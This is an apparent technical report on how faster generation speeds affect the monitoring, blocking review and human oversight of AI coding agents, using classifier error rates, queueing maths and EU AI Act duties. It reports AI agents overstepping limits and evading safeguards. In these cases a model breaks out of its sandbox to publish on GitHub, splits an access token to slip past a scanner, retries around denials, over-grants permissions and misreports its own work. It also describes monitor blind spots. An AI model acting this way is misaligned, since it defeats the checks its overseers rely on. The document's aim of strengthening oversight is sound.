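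The result depends heavily on the tools. The next table gives the number of steps in 60 seconds for three kinds of tool call.

| Tool call | 50 tokens/s | 300 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s, such as reading a file | 7 | 39 | 82 |
| 2 s, as in the first table | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 30 s, such as running a set of tests | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

An agent that mostly waits for tests takes about a quarter more steps in the same time on the fastest tier, while one that makes quick calls takes 11 times as many. Sending a message or deleting a record is usually a quick call, so an operator should measure the speed of tools that can do damage separately from the average.

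Running several agents multiplies the number of steps. Four agents at 50 tokens per second take as many steps per minute as one agent at 750, so a company that runs agents in teams already has this problem at standard speed. Ten agents at 750 tokens per second would take about 7,100 steps in 30 minutes.

These figures assume that the lag stays the same, which requires a monitor that can keep up with the agent. Suppose a monitor reviews one step at a time and takes 5 seconds for each. At 50 tokens per second, a new step arrives every 10 seconds and the monitor is idle half the time. At 750 tokens per second, steps arrive about twice as fast as the monitor can review them. After ten minutes, the agent has taken 237 steps and the monitor has reviewed 120, so the newest action will wait nearly ten minutes to be reviewed. To prevent this backlog, the operator can run more copies of the monitor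 or have it review several steps in one pass.

The number of steps matters most for harm that builds up, such as copying customer records one page at a time. If a single command deletes the database, the damage is complete after 2 seconds, so a parallel check that returns its verdict after 60 seconds is too late at every speed in the tables, including standard service.

### The cost of waiting

A blocking check prevents the deletion at any speed, but the agent has to wait for the check to finish. Suppose a reviewing model takes 3 seconds per check. The 7.2 percent in the last column is the share of actions that needed review in a sample of OpenAI's internal use.

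| Generation speed | No check | Every step waits | 7.2% of steps wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 10 s per step | 13 s (30% longer) | 10.2 s (2% longer) |
| 300 tokens/s | 3.3 s per step | 6.3 s (90% longer) | 3.5 s (6% longer) |
| 750 tokens/s | 2.5 s per step | 5.5 s (118% longer) | 2.7 s (9% longer) |

The agent at 750 tokens per second spends more than half its time waiting if every step needs approval first. Holding only selected steps for approval keeps most of the speed the customer paid for, and choosing those steps well saves far more time than making the check a second faster.

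### Automated review in coding tools

Coding tools used to ask the user to approve any action that might be risky. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can now have a second model decide instead, and both send that model only some of the agent's actions.

Codex relies on a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit one folder and run local commands without network access. The second model, Auto-review, examines only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. According to OpenAI, these include commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, and calls to some connected apps. If Auto-review denies a request, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method or ask the user.

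Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Claude Code decides whether to check an action based on its type. Reading and searching files needs no check, because these tools can't change anything. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control, the system that records every change to the code. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and delegating work to another agent. It first decides in a single token whether to block the action,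 with instructions to block if in doubt. If it chooses to block, the same model reads the case again and reasons about it before making a final decision.

Only the second stage, which writes out its reasoning, would gain much from hardware built to generate text quickly. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI tracks added latency, but neither company's account gives the delay in seconds, so a customer on a fast tier has to measure it.

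Both companies have published error rates.

| System and test | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 83% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94.3% |
| Codex, synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 90.3% |
| Codex, synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 99.3% |

The first row is the most realistic but the least precise. Claude Code's classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

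In the same test, the quick yes-or-no stage missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 dangerous actions but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions in ordinary traffic. The second stage cut false blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent, because it released about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. For commands that could destroy something valuable, an operator might reasonably skip the second stage and ask a person about everything the first one blocks.

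Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later, larger test in which the classifier blocked 89 percent of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code repository, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic had never had access to some of those attacks, which is evidence that the improvement was not limited to known cases.

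Codex did less well in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Planted instructions succeeded in 19 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and in 5.8 percent with Auto-review, so the review prevented about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In OpenAI's own test, the figure for planted instructions was 99.3 percent. The two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, but the gap is a reason to test a reviewer on attacks that its maker did not write. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against the three Claude models with their classifier on. This is little evidence of the classifier's effect, because only about 0.1 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any checks.

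### Retries and false alarms at higher speed

An agent that receives a denial can try again. If a classifier misses 17 percent of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, three attempts give a 43 percent chance that at least one gets through. The chance is lower if the agent repeats the same command, since the verdict will usually be the same, but a capable model can vary the command. On a fast tier, each new attempt takes only a few seconds.

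Both tools limit retries. Claude Code hands the decision to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no user is present. Codex also stops after repeated denials. These limits count denied attempts, so they work equally well at any speed, whereas a limit of three denials per minute would need adjusting as models got faster.

In long sessions, false denials alone can reach the total of 20. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, this happens after about 5,000 checked actions. With the step times from the first table, that takes 14 hours at 50 tokens per second and three and a half hours at 750. Many actions skip the classifier, so real sessions would take longer to reach the total, but the fast agent would still need a person about four times as often.

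Training can also make a model less likely to work around a denial. OpenAI tested this by placing models in office tasks just after Auto-review had refused a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and in 0.3 percent it exploited a gap in a badly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra never tried. Both models were more likely to look for a way around a warning from the environment, such as an access error, than around an explicit refusal. Astra did so in 19 percent of runs and Sol in 64 percent.

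### Monitors that follow the whole session

Auto-review cannot catch harm that an agent does inside the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists this among the tool's limits. A monitor that reads the whole session covers more, but it usually runs alongside the agent.

OpenAI first built such monitors for the coding agents its own staff used. In March 2026, it was monitoring nearly all of these agents and sending the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later version for a model that could work alone for very long periods. This monitor could pause the session and alert the user, who could resume the work if the alarm was false.

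OpenAI had added it after incidents with that model. In one, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. At four times the speed, as in the first table, the same work would have taken 15 minutes, less than the time OpenAI allowed for getting a serious case to a person. This estimate is rough because the model's mix of writing and tool use is unknown.

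After agents broke into the systems of another AI company in July, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called for safeguards that operate at the agents' speed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitor for training, testing and other internal work. Activation classifiers run on every token and pass suspicious cases to a series of slower automated investigators, which read the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

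If the two stages together took the full hour, an agent with the step times in the first table would take 360 steps at 50 tokens per second, or about 1,420 at 750, before anyone paused it. Most of that hour goes to investigation and human judgement, which faster chips would not shorten much. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, compared with the 1 percent Anthropic estimates for its two-stage check on text.

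### The monitor for GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI extended a similar monitor to customers who use Astra with tools. The monitor runs at "significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It looks for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes nobody requested. How the customer accesses the model determines what the monitor can do.

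| Interface | Monitored | Can stop the work automatically |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | yes | yes; in some products the user can review the case and resume |
| Responses API, with linked requests | yes | yes; nobody can resume the conversation |
| Responses API, with unlinked requests | yes, each request separately | no; the customer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions | no | no |

OpenAI counts requests as linked if the customer uses stored reasoning, a continuously open connection (WebSockets), or OpenAI's method of condensing a long conversation. Without one of these, the monitor cannot identify which requests belong together, so it cannot follow an agent's work across steps, and a harmful plan spread over 20 requests looks like 20 separate events. OpenAI leaves out Chat Completions because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

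For unlinked requests, the alert goes to the customer's server. If that server only emails an engineer, the agent keeps running until someone reads the message. The customer could instead program the server to cut off the agent's access to important systems immediately and let the engineer restore it later. For linked requests, OpenAI suggests that applications give someone a way to review what the agent had done before it was stopped.

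Serious cases are rare in OpenAI's tests. The company had Astra redo the last part of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using simulated tools. The monitor flagged 34 results, or about one in 1,600, as behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged 73 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Faster agents can lead an organisation to run more tasks, though speed probably does not change the rate of flags per task. An organisation that runs 10,000 such tasks a day would expect about six serious flags from Astra, and about 25 if it ran four times as many tasks.

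The monitor can also miss things, especially if the model is trying to hide them. OpenAI told Astra to carry out a secret side task, such as disabling monitoring, while doing ordinary coding work. A monitor tuned to catch as much as possible, with access to the full record, missed almost nothing. OpenAI's internal production monitor did worse, and sometimes did not give the sabotage the top priority that pages the security team. Staff handle lower-priority flags less urgently, so this kind of error adds to the lag even when the monitor raises a flag.

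### Choosing which actions wait

OpenAI runs Codex internally on the principle that everyday low-risk actions should proceed freely and "higher-risk actions should stop for review". An action is high-risk for this purpose if nobody can fully undo it or if it gives the agent more power over later steps. All other actions can run while a monitor checks them in parallel.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Check |
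|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | yes | parallel |
| Running tests in a sandbox without network access | yes, by discarding the sandbox | parallel |
| Deleting work that nobody has saved elsewhere | no | blocking |
| Sending a message, publishing a file, making a payment | no, or only with others' help | blocking |
| Restarting or changing a live database | partly; a backup does not undo the outage | blocking |
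| Granting permissions, creating access keys, switching off logs | yes, but not what the agent did in the meantime | blocking |

The last row covers actions that look harmless because someone can reverse them with one click. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to set up a helper to fix failing code checks every hour. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. A monitor might flag this within a minute, but if nobody responds, the helper can use those permissions every hour.

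The same command can fall into different rows in different circumstances. Resetting a code folder destroys work only if the user has unsaved changes, so Claude Code now gives its classifier the folder's current status before such a command. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted. For its own analysis, Anthropic rates harm from 0, for a fully reversible action in the local workspace, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. An operator could use a similar scale to set the harm rating at which actions have to wait.

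Users can defeat the rule by exempting too much. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an exemption that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these exemptions covered any command that starts Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Claude Code ignores such broad exemptions while its classifier is on. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff. A customer who pays for speed has an extra reason to write such exemptions, so an operator should check them before moving a project to a fast tier.

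### Harm built from acceptable steps

One objection to checking individual steps is that an agent can cause serious harm without taking any step that a check would block. OpenAI's long-running model came close to doing this when it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and had the program join them when it ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. In its reasoning, the model stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

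A blocking check can catch some of this by reading more than one command. Claude Code's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the program does. It also reads the user's earlier messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve a bad action. So it could detect a split token from the commands, but it would not see the model's admission of what it was doing.

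Long sessions create a related problem even if the agent has no harmful plan. OpenAI gave its always-on agents, called dots, a series of related tasks with different limits on what they were allowed to do. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into another, occurred in 8.6 percent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent of runs with ten. A fast agent gets through more tasks in an hour, so an operator who restarts sessions at fixed intervals would need shorter intervals.

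One reply to the objection is to add up small signs of trouble. Suppose a monitor gives each step a suspicion score x between 0 and 1, and keeps a running total:

S (new) = max(0, S (old) + x − a)

The allowance a stops the total from rising during ordinary work. If a is 0.05, harmless steps that score 0.02 keep the total at zero. Steps that score 0.15 each add 0.10, so the total reaches an alarm threshold of 1 after ten steps, although none would trigger an alarm alone.

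If the score is part of a blocking check, the agent stops after those ten steps at any speed. If a parallel monitor calculates it with a 60-second lag, the agent takes another 6 steps at 50 tokens per second and another 24 at 750, for totals of 16 and 34. An operator can combine the two methods by making every action wait for the check once the total score passes a lower threshold, say 0.5. Most sessions would never reach that threshold and would lose no time.

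OpenAI's monitor for the long-running model judges the whole session more flexibly, by asking a model what the sequence of actions is working towards. In replays of a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop. Its low rating was partly due to luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

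Limits on permissions work even if every check fails. An agent that can read only one customer's records can't copy the whole database, even if each request looks innocent. Limits on quantity also help. A cap of 1,000 records per task protects equally well at any speed, but an hourly cap of the same size may never affect a slow agent and may interrupt a fast one doing legitimate work, which tempts the operator to raise the cap.

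### Limiting how far the agent gets ahead

An operator can also let the agent run ahead of a parallel monitor, but only by a fixed number of steps. This does for actions what a hold-back buffer does for text. If the agent may be at most N steps ahead and the monitor lag is L seconds, the average time per step becomes the larger of

k/v + t and L/N

With a lag of 60 seconds and a limit of ten steps, L/N is 6 seconds. The standard agent, at 50 tokens per second, takes 10 seconds per step, so it never waits. The fast agent, at 750 tokens per second, slows from 2.5 to 6 seconds per step, making it 1.7 times as fast as the standard agent instead of four times. With a 20-second lag, the fast agent would not wait either. With a 30-minute lag, each step would take three minutes, so the method needs an automated monitor.

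The harness can delay an action's effect instead of delaying the agent. It can hold outgoing messages in an outbox for 60 seconds, or move deleted files to a separate folder and erase them the next day. The length of the delay depends on the monitor's lag in seconds, so faster generation doesn't require a longer delay. But with faster generation, about 24 later steps, instead of 6, may build on an action before the monitor rejects it.

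For changes to files or databases, the harness can run the command on a temporary copy while the check runs, and apply the result only after approval. If the command takes 2 seconds and the check takes 3, the check adds 1 second to each step instead of 3. This doesn't work for emails or payments, because they take effect outside any copy the harness controls.

Once an action has gone through, the remaining option is to undo it. If the system saves its state regularly, an operator can restore the last state saved before the harmful step. This also discards the legitimate work that followed, but a fast agent can redo that work as quickly as it did the first time. The time lost is about equal to the monitor lag, whether the agent took 6 steps or 24 in that time.

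Restoring files doesn't help if other people have already used what the agent released. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission that its long-running model had made without permission, but several participants in the public benchmark had already read it. They used its method in their own entries, and six later record submissions cite it.

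## What human reviewers can still do

Adults read silently at about four words a second. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 people on short Dutch texts and found an average of 252 words a minute, close to the 240 reported in an earlier review. Four words is a little over five tokens, so even standard service produces text far faster than people read it, and a model writing 750 tokens per second is about 140 times as fast as a reader.

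A person takes 75 seconds to read an agent step of 400 tokens. At standard speed, a step takes 10 seconds, so a company would need seven or eight people to read everything one agent writes. At 750 tokens per second, a step takes 2.5 seconds and the company would need 30 people. Both are impractical, so people see only a selection of the work. Faster serving changes how many decisions reach them per hour.

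People can approve an agent's actions one by one, judge the cases that an automated check has flagged, or audit a sample of finished work. On a fast serving tier, the person approving each action becomes the bottleneck, and reviewers get more flagged cases to judge in the same time. An audit needs hardly any more staff.

### Approving actions one by one

An agent that needs approval for every step has to wait for the user's answer each time. A user who spends 10 seconds on each prompt gets 180 steps an hour from the standard agent and 288 from the fast one. A user who clicks "approve" after one second gets 327 and 1,029. Users who approve carelessly therefore get 1.8 times as much work done at standard speed and 3.6 times as much on the fast tier, so the fast tier gives them a stronger incentive to stop reading.

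Many users have already stopped reviewing commands closely, even at ordinary speeds. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in an earlier count. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do object when they have something worth reading.

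Anthropic tested human reviewers more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If the decline depends on the number of prompts and a user takes 5 seconds to answer each one, the user reaches the fiftieth prompt in 12.5 minutes with the standard agent and in about 6 minutes with the fast one.

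The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated classifier. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the test results. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 percent with the classifier on. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

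Other users switch off the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. New users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share passes 40 percent by about the 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

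*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide sensibly. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A better prompt would show what the command will change and whether the user can undo it.

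Some tools use past approvals to decide which future actions need approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that tools should not treat it as a standing preference. On a fast tier, a tool that learned from past approvals would collect hasty ones sooner and then apply them to later actions.

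### Judging flagged cases

A reviewer who sees only flagged cases doesn't slow down the other work, but the number of cases grows with the number of steps. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents at standard speed, each taking 6 steps a minute, and a monitor flags 0.1 percent of steps. The company gets 6 flags a minute. If each takes 2 minutes to judge, the work fully occupies

6 × 2 = 12 reviewers.

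At 750 tokens per second, the agents take 24 steps a minute, the monitor raises 24 flags, and the work occupies 48 reviewers.

Twelve reviewers are not enough for the standard service, however, because flags arrive unevenly. When several come at once, a queue forms, and only spare time can clear it. An idle minute earlier in the day doesn't help, since nobody can review a flag before it exists. For a single reviewer who is busy a share u of the time, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

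wait = 2 minutes × u / (1 − u)

A flag waits an average of 2 minutes for a reviewer who is busy half the time, 18 minutes for one who is busy 90 percent of the time, and 38 minutes for one who is busy 95 percent of the time. These figures come from a formula that assumes flags arrive at random and review times vary widely around the average.

Sharing one queue among many reviewers shortens the wait, because someone is more likely to be free. The table applies the shared-queue formula to the example.

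| Agent speed | Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 13 | 92% | 85 s |
| 50 tokens/s | 14 | 86% | 29 s |
| 50 tokens/s | 16 | 75% | 6 s |
| 750 tokens/s | 49 | 98% | 100 s |
| 750 tokens/s | 50 | 96% | 42 s |
| 750 tokens/s | 54 | 89% | 6 s |

The larger team needs proportionately fewer spare people to give the same 6-second wait, but this makes it less able to absorb extra flags. If flags rose by 15 percent, the standard service would need about 14 of its 16 reviewers and could still keep up. The fast tier would need 55 reviewers but has only 54, so its queue would keep growing. Flags also tend to cluster, for instance after a faulty software update, so real waits would be longer. Covering each desk every hour of the week takes about five employees, so the standard service needs roughly 80 people and the fast one roughly 270.

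If the company moves its agents to the fast tier and keeps 16 reviewers, they clear 8 flags a minute while the monitor raises 24. After an hour, 960 flags are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours, during which its agent takes 2,880 more steps. If flagged agents pause until someone reviews them, the queue can't grow without limit, but two-thirds of the agents will be paused or under review at any time. The whole group completes 8,000 steps a minute, only a third more than at standard speed. A customer who buys speed without adding reviewers either loses most of the added speed or lets agents keep working while their flags wait for review.

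#### Raising the threshold

The company can also keep its staff at 12 reviewers by flagging only 0.025 percent of steps on the fast tier instead of 0.1 percent. Suppose one step in 100,000 is dangerous, and the stricter threshold raises the share of dangerous steps that the monitor misses from 7 to 12 percent. At standard speed with the old threshold, the monitor misses one dangerous step every four hours. On the fast tier with the new threshold, it misses nearly two an hour. More than half of this sevenfold increase comes from the extra steps and would happen even with the old threshold.

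The higher threshold has the advantage that about one flag in 28 is a real danger, compared with fewer than one in 100 at the old setting. People miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 percent in a simulated baggage search raised the miss rate fourfold, and trained radiologists and security officers show the same effect. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms are in a similar position. An automated second check that removes false alarms first would reduce the number of reviewers needed and keep them more alert, provided it doesn't also remove the real cases.

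*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires, judging the first 25 cases perfectly and then losing two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20 percent. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through when this reviewer checked every action, compared with 42 percent when the reviewer checked only 64 percent of the actions. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by burying one malicious action among dozens of harmless requests.

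Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires and did not measure it, so a company cannot use the model to decide how many cases to send. The model does show that an extra flag tires the reviewer as well as taking up time. In the staffing example, a fully occupied reviewer finishes the 25th case after 50 minutes, which supports keeping shifts short.

#### Over-reliance and handover

Reviewers usually see the monitor's verdict when they open a flagged case. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. A review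 tool could hide the monitor's verdict until reviewers have entered their own, though this would make each review longer and so require more staff.

People can also overrule a correct warning. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which an automated reviewer passed doubtful actions to users without software backgrounds. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 44 participants who had this reviewer approved 46 percent of these actions.

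A reviewer also needs time to understand a case before acting on it. Research on automated driving distinguishes taking the controls from regaining control of the car. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a simulator study in which 30 people took an average of 3.1 seconds to react to a request to take over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers managed to brake after taking over but could do nothing else to avoid a collision.

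Unlike a driver, who can see the road, a reviewer called to an agent has to read what it has done. If the agent has worked alone for ten minutes at standard speed, it has taken 60 steps, which would take 75 minutes to read. On the fast tier it has taken 240 steps, which would take five hours. The staffing example allows 2 minutes per flag, which is only enough time to read a few steps or a summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work, so a summary should come from the log of actions and not from the agent.

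### Auditing samples afterwards

Auditors choose how much to read, so a faster model doesn't automatically give them more work. The precision of an audit depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, not on how many steps the agents took. If auditors check n randomly chosen steps and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of bad steps is below about

3 / n

If reviewers find no problems in a sample of 300 steps, they can estimate that the problem rate is below 1 percent. If they find none in a sample of 3,000, they can estimate that it is below 0.1 percent. At 2 minutes per step, reviewing the larger sample takes 100 hours on either tier. A company that audits a fixed percentage of its traffic would need four times as many auditors on the fast tier, with little benefit if it only wants to know the rate.

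A random sample is a poor way to find a single serious event. The 1,000 agents take 8.6 million steps a day at standard speed and 35 million on the fast tier, so a daily sample of 3,000 steps would almost certainly miss any particular one. On the fast tier, the agents also take about four times as many steps before an audit reveals a fault. To keep that number the same as at standard speed, a company that audits weekly would have to audit about every two days.

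Auditors must also be able to recognise a fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw agents at work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. All of this would pass as oversight in a log that records only whether a person opened a file or ran a test.

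Companies can measure how well auditors find faults by planting known ones among the real cases, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Whether this also makes auditors more attentive is less certain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also made them raise more false alarms.

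### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include certain systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and some safety components of regulated products. The requirement depends on how a company uses the system, so a coding agent or a fast tier is not automatically high-risk.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The people in charge must be able to:

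- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- intervene, or use a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state

The EU AI Act requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

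Article 14 sets no maximum reaction time and does not require a person to approve every decision. But a company whose reviewers reach a flag two hours late would have trouble arguing that they oversee the system effectively during use. The article also requires oversight measures to suit the system's autonomy, so a company has reason to reassess its staffing when it moves an agent to a faster tier.

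The requirement does not apply yet because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The technical standards that would spell out the duties are also late, and by October only one, on quality management, had appeared.

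The clause on automation bias may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the clause requires the provider to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises at the company using the system, where workload and time pressure also contribute. Awareness alone would not help a reviewer with 960 cases waiting. It is also hard to prove that bias affected a decision without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier propose standards that refer to current research and hold both the provider and the company using the system accountable.

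### Setting policy and handling exceptions

One response to these limits is to stop asking people to approve routine actions. People would instead decide in advance what agents may do, review plans, and step in when something unusual happens. The main argument is that a rule takes the same effort to write whether it governs 6 steps a minute or 24. Another is that people seem to pay more attention to plans, since Claude Code users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject single commands.

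Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits and plan with the agent before it starts, as well as watching it and reviewing the result. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who leaves three or four sessions running with the classifier on, but checks each code review before it goes to another team.

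Ben Green, a researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, would move the human decision even earlier. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, his proposal would require an institution to justify its use of a system, produce evidence that it works, and then get democratic approval for the plan. This suits a public agency better than a programmer using an agent, but it does not require anyone to work at a machine's speed.

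The opposing argument is that under such arrangements the person formally in charge no longer decides anything. Yan tested the idea with 113 participants, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group chose whether to approve or block each action, one used the automated reviewer, and one wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The group with rules blocked about 40 percent of the excessive actions, while the group that reviewed each action blocked 60 percent and the group with the automated reviewer blocked 54 percent.

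The rules failed mostly because they postponed the decision. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered. The actions were mild, the setting was artificial, and Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, so the size of the gap between the groups is uncertain. The experiment is still evidence against policies made up mostly of "ask" rules, which on a fast tier would bring back the prompts they were meant to replace.

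Mitchell and colleagues raise a longer-term problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more work, its operators get less practice and are less prepared for the difficult cases it leaves them. Someone who handles only exceptions no longer sees what normal work looks like. Faster agents make this worse if the company responds by sending people a smaller share of the cases.

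The evidence supports taking people out of routine approvals, where they catch little, but only if the policy contains firm decisions and the reviewers keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their expertise in the underlying work. That also requires more staff. If reviewers spend one day in five doing the same kind of work as the agents, the 54 desks on the fast tier need about 68 people.

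## Stopping a model or an agent in time

An alarm does not halt an agent. A person or a program still has to work out what the alarm means, decide to stop the work and send the order, and the machines need time to carry it out. The total delay has five parts:

T = detect + interpret + decide + send + take effect

Monitor lag covers the first two. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Part of the delay | Automatic stop | Person on call |
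|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 s | 5 s |
| Interpret | 3 s, by a reviewing model | 10 min, to reach someone who then reads the log |
| Decide | none, because a rule decides in advance | 8 min, to consult whoever owns the work |
| Send the order | under 1 s | nearly 2 min, to find the right control |
| Take effect | 2 s, while the current command finishes | 2 s |
| Total | about 10 s | about 20 min |

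If an automatic stop takes ten seconds, an agent with the step times used earlier takes one more step at 50 tokens per second and four at 750. If a person takes twenty minutes to stop it, the agent takes 120 more steps at the slower speed and about 470 at the faster one. The fast tier therefore roughly quadruples the number of steps, but replacing the person with an automatic stop divides it by about 120. Most of the twenty minutes is spent reaching people and getting their agreement, which faster chips don't speed up.

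Suppose the damage becomes irreversible after n steps of s seconds each. A stop comes in time only if

T < n × s

With n = 100, the limit is nearly 17 minutes on the standard tier, at 50 tokens per second, and just over 4 minutes on the fast tier, at 750. Speed therefore changes the outcome only for stops that take between 4 and 17 minutes, since shorter stops are early enough on both tiers and longer ones are too late on both. For example, an on-call engineer who takes ten minutes to halt an agent would be in time on the standard tier but too late on the fast one.

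### What a stop can reach

The table lists possible targets from the narrowest to the widest, with order-of-magnitude estimates of the time each stop takes.

| Target of the stop | Time to take effect | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One response | under a second | commands already sent, the agent's other sessions |
| A session | seconds | programs it started, jobs it queued, helper agents |
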